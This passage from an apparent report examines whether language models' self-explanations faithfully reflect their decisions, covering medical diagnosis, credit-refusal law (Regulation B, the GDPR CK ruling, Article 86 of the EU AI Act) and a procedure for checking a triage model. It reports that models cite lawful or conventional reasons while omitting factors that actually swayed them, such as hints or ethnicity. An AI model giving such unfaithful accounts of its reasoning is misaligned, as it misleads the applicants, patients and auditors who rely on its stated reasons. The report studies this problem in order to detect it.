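In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT answered 92 percent of the questions correctly without a hint and all of them correctly with a hint that pointed to the right answer. The hint therefore seems to have produced the correct diagnosis on about eight questions. For those questions, an explanation that cited only the patient's symptoms would have been medically sound but incomplete, because it would have left out the hint.

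The same can happen when a referral letter mentions a suspected diagnosis, so a doctor who wants an independent second opinion should leave the suspicion out.

A shortcut can also work for years and then fail. Bolla and colleagues describe a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well on exams but miss the patient whose heart tracing points to another cause. A teacher will not notice the gap if the student explains each correct answer with a textbook list of symptoms, but can correct it before it harms anyone if the student admits to relying on age and confusion.

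A faithful explanation is especially useful when the diagnosis is wrong. If it shows that the model relied on a blood test from the wrong patient, a doctor can quickly correct the mistake.

### Legal duties to explain refusals

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders who refuse credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

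In the commentary's example, a lender that refused credit partly because of a car's age must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. A language model's rationale may not meet this requirement, because the true reason can look odd and the model, like the shoppers who chose stockings, tends to give a conventional one.

European law approaches the question through data protection. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), CK had a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight,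 and refused to say more, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court held that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at her score.

An expert appointed by a second Austrian court listed the information CK would need as a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

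The expert also wanted CK to see other scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the explanation was accurate.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, disclosing a complex formula or algorithm does not meet this duty, because an ordinary person cannot readily understand it. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

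The ruling also suggests that it may be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is the most practical part of the ruling for a bank that uses a language model, because the bank can get this information by changing fields and rerunning the model.

This right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank may argue that the GDPR's rules on such decisions do not apply if an employee made the final decision.

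### Article 86 and its start date

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some of those cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III (with one category excepted), even if an employee signed the decision letter. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

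Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not yet help many people. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed many duties for Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment. The amending text (Council of the European Union, 2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for these systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not postpone it, so it keeps the Act's general start date, which *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) also gives as 2 August 2026.

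However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. The amended Article 111 also limits the Act's reach. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to the organisations using it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

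A bank that has used the same credit model since spring 2026 could therefore argue that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though a court may read the text differently. For now, a person refused credit by a fully automated system has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### A model's rationale as evidence of compliance

Regulation B and the ruling in CK's case both require an explanation of how a decision was made, and Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in it. A bank might want to meet these requirements by asking its model why it refused an application and copying the reply into a letter. The reply shows that the model can produce a lawful reason, but it is weak evidence that the application was refused for that reason.

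How weak depends on whether the model would have written something different if an unlawful factor had decided the case. Suppose such a factor, for example ethnic origin inferred from a name, tipped 10 percent of a bank's refusals. The model cites only lawful factors in 98 percent of the other refusals and in 95 percent of the tainted ones. After reading a rationale that cites only lawful factors, an auditor should lower her estimate that the refusal was tainted from 10 percent to

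0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7 percent

The numbers are invented, but the hiring experiments described earlier give a reason to expect something similar. In those experiments, the models' reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, even when these could bias the outcome. Reading a thousand such rationales would not help the auditor much, because nearly all would look lawful under either assumption. She would learn far more by changing the names on a few hundred applications and running them again.

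A traditional credit score has a formula and a value for each factor, so a firm can look up which factors lowered an applicant's score. A language model has no list like the Austrian expert's, and any weight it states for income is another self-explanation.

A bank has at least two better options. It can let a traditional scoring formula make the decision and use the language model only to explain the result in plain words. Or it can keep the model's decision and base the letter on reruns. For example, if the model refused an applicant in 20 of 20 runs but approved her in 19 of 20 when the bank raised her income by 6,000 euros, the bank can tell her that this increase would very probably have changed the result. Because that statement describes the system's behaviour, it holds whatever the model writes about itself. It may still leave out other principal reasons, which Regulation B would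 require the bank to find and name.

### Explanations as arguments for a person to assess

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to assess. In medicine, a system could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Software would restrict the model to producing arguments so that it never issued a verdict. Several models could also produce arguments for different conclusions, and their disagreement would be useful because it would give the doctor more to consider.

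Checking a model's argument against the evidence avoids much of the problem of faithfulness. If a model's explanation is that a patient's rash suggests measles, the doctor can look at the rash and check the vaccination record. If she then decides on grounds she has checked herself, she can give her own account as the reason in the patient's file.

A loan officer who checks the model's arguments against the bank's rules can likewise give the applicant the reason that persuaded her. That reason satisfies the law only if she did check the arguments and based her decision on it. If she approves every recommendation in 20 seconds, the model's recommendation is in effect the decision, and her signature does not make the model's stated rationale the actual reason for it. Under Article 86, the applicant could also ask what role the model played.

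Herrewijnen and colleagues advise treating explanations as arguments, but they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Despite the apparent conflict, these positions are largely compatible, because faithfulness matters less when people have checked the stated reason themselves before acting. A doctor who has examined the rash acts on her own finding, whereas a patient who changes his medication because a chatbot cited a drug interaction is relying on the chatbot unless he asks a pharmacist.

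Herrewijnen and colleagues also see a role for models in explaining the output of other tools. For example, a model could turn the factor weights of a credit score into a letter that an applicant can understand. They recommend strict instructions, a fixed output format and a separate check of the text, because models sometimes add or omit causes in such a summary. A program could do part of this check by comparing every factor in the letter with the list from the scoring formula.

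Their paper is an opinion piece with no experiment, and the proposal depends on people being able to judge the arguments. In the studies of reliance described earlier, people often accepted wrong answers that came with a consistent explanation. Doctors know more about their patients than those participants knew about South America, but they are short of time. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend testing whether such explanations improve people's decisions and how much time they take. A hospital should do this before it adopts the idea.

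The approach fails when no person reviews the decision. If a system refuses benefit claims automatically, nobody weighs its arguments before the refusal takes effect. Its explanations can still help a claimant appeal or an auditor look for errors, but only after the harm, and many people never appeal. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that in fully autonomous, high-stakes systems, self-explanations are not enough without monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

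### Checking a triage recommendation

Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest how soon emergency patients should see a doctor. A 67-year-old woman with diabetes reports nausea, tiredness and pain in her upper back since the morning, and her pulse is 104. The model recommends a routine wait of up to two hours, mainly because she has no chest pain. The hospital can check this recommendation in four steps.

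| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same notes | Large random variation in the recommendation or the reason | A mistake that all runs share | 20 model calls and no staff time |
| Reword the notes | Strong dependence on the wordings that the hospital compares | Whether the reason is faithful | 20 calls per version, plus a clinician's check of each version |
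| Change the cited factor | That the factor makes no difference in this case | Factors that the reason leaves out | 20 calls per change, plus a clinician to choose realistic changes |
| Compare with an independent assessment | A disagreement with clinical judgement that nobody has noticed | Whether the model used the clinician's reasons | About ten minutes of a clinician's time |

If 17 of 20 reruns recommend a routine wait and three recommend urgent care, the hospital should treat the case as undecided, because the patient's wait depends partly on chance. Even 20 routine recommendations would not rule out an "urgent" rate of up to about 14 percent, because a model with that rate would produce 20 routine recommendations in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰).

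Next, a nurse replaces "nausea and fatigue" with the patient's own words, "feels sick and worn out". If only nine of 20 runs now recommend a routine wait, the patient's place in the queue depends on who typed the notes. The hospital needs to run each version repeatedly, or it could mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

A clinician should compare a paraphrased question with the original, because the paraphrase can lose information. In an example from Bolla and colleagues, the original question described a newborn with a small jaw and a cleft palate. The quoted part of one paraphrase mentioned only "distinct facial features", and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer. The paper describes the clinical content as identical, but the lost detail may have caused the change.

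The hospital then tests the stated reason by changing "no chest pain" to "chest pain". It should not just delete the phrase, because the input would then leave open whether the patient has chest pain. If 19 of 20 runs now recommend urgent care, compared with three before, the absence of chest pain clearly affects the model's recommendation.

If the recommendation stays the same, the clinician should change a second finding along with the first, in case either was sufficient.

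She should also change a few factors that the model did not cite. Suppose describing the patient as a man raises the number of urgent recommendations from 3 to 11. The patient's sex then influences the result, but the explanation leaves it out. Sex affects the risk of some diseases, so the difference may be medically justified, and the clinician has to judge whether it is.

So far, the stated reason is faithful, since the absence of chest pain did influence the recommendation, but it is still a bad reason. Heart attacks can occur without chest pain, especially in women and people with diabetes. A clinician who has not seen the model's answer might write that the patient's age, diabetes, back pain and fast pulse call for an immediate heart tracing. Only a comparison with that assessment shows that the model has faithfully described unsound reasoning.

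The clinician should write her assessment before she reads the model's, or its explanation may influence her. Using a second model as the check costs less, but it is less independent of the first model than she is. Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons, in which case their agreement does not confirm the reasoning of either. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models agreed on 81 percent of answers on average, but the overlap between the concepts they cited was only 0.088.

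The whole procedure is too slow to run while a patient waits, but the hospital can run all four steps on past cases before it introduces the model, and repeat them after each update. Each case has nine versions of the notes (the original, three rewordings and five with a changed factor), and running each version 20 times takes 180 model calls. For 100 past cases, that is 18,000 calls, or $180 at one cent each. The independent assessments alone take a clinician about 17 hours, at ten minutes per case.

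For live patients, the hospital can run the 20 repetitions automatically while a nurse makes her own assessment. The more urgent of the two recommendations should determine how soon the patient sees a doctor. This will sometimes bring a patient forward unnecessarily and make others wait somewhat longer, but a missed heart attack would usually do more harm.
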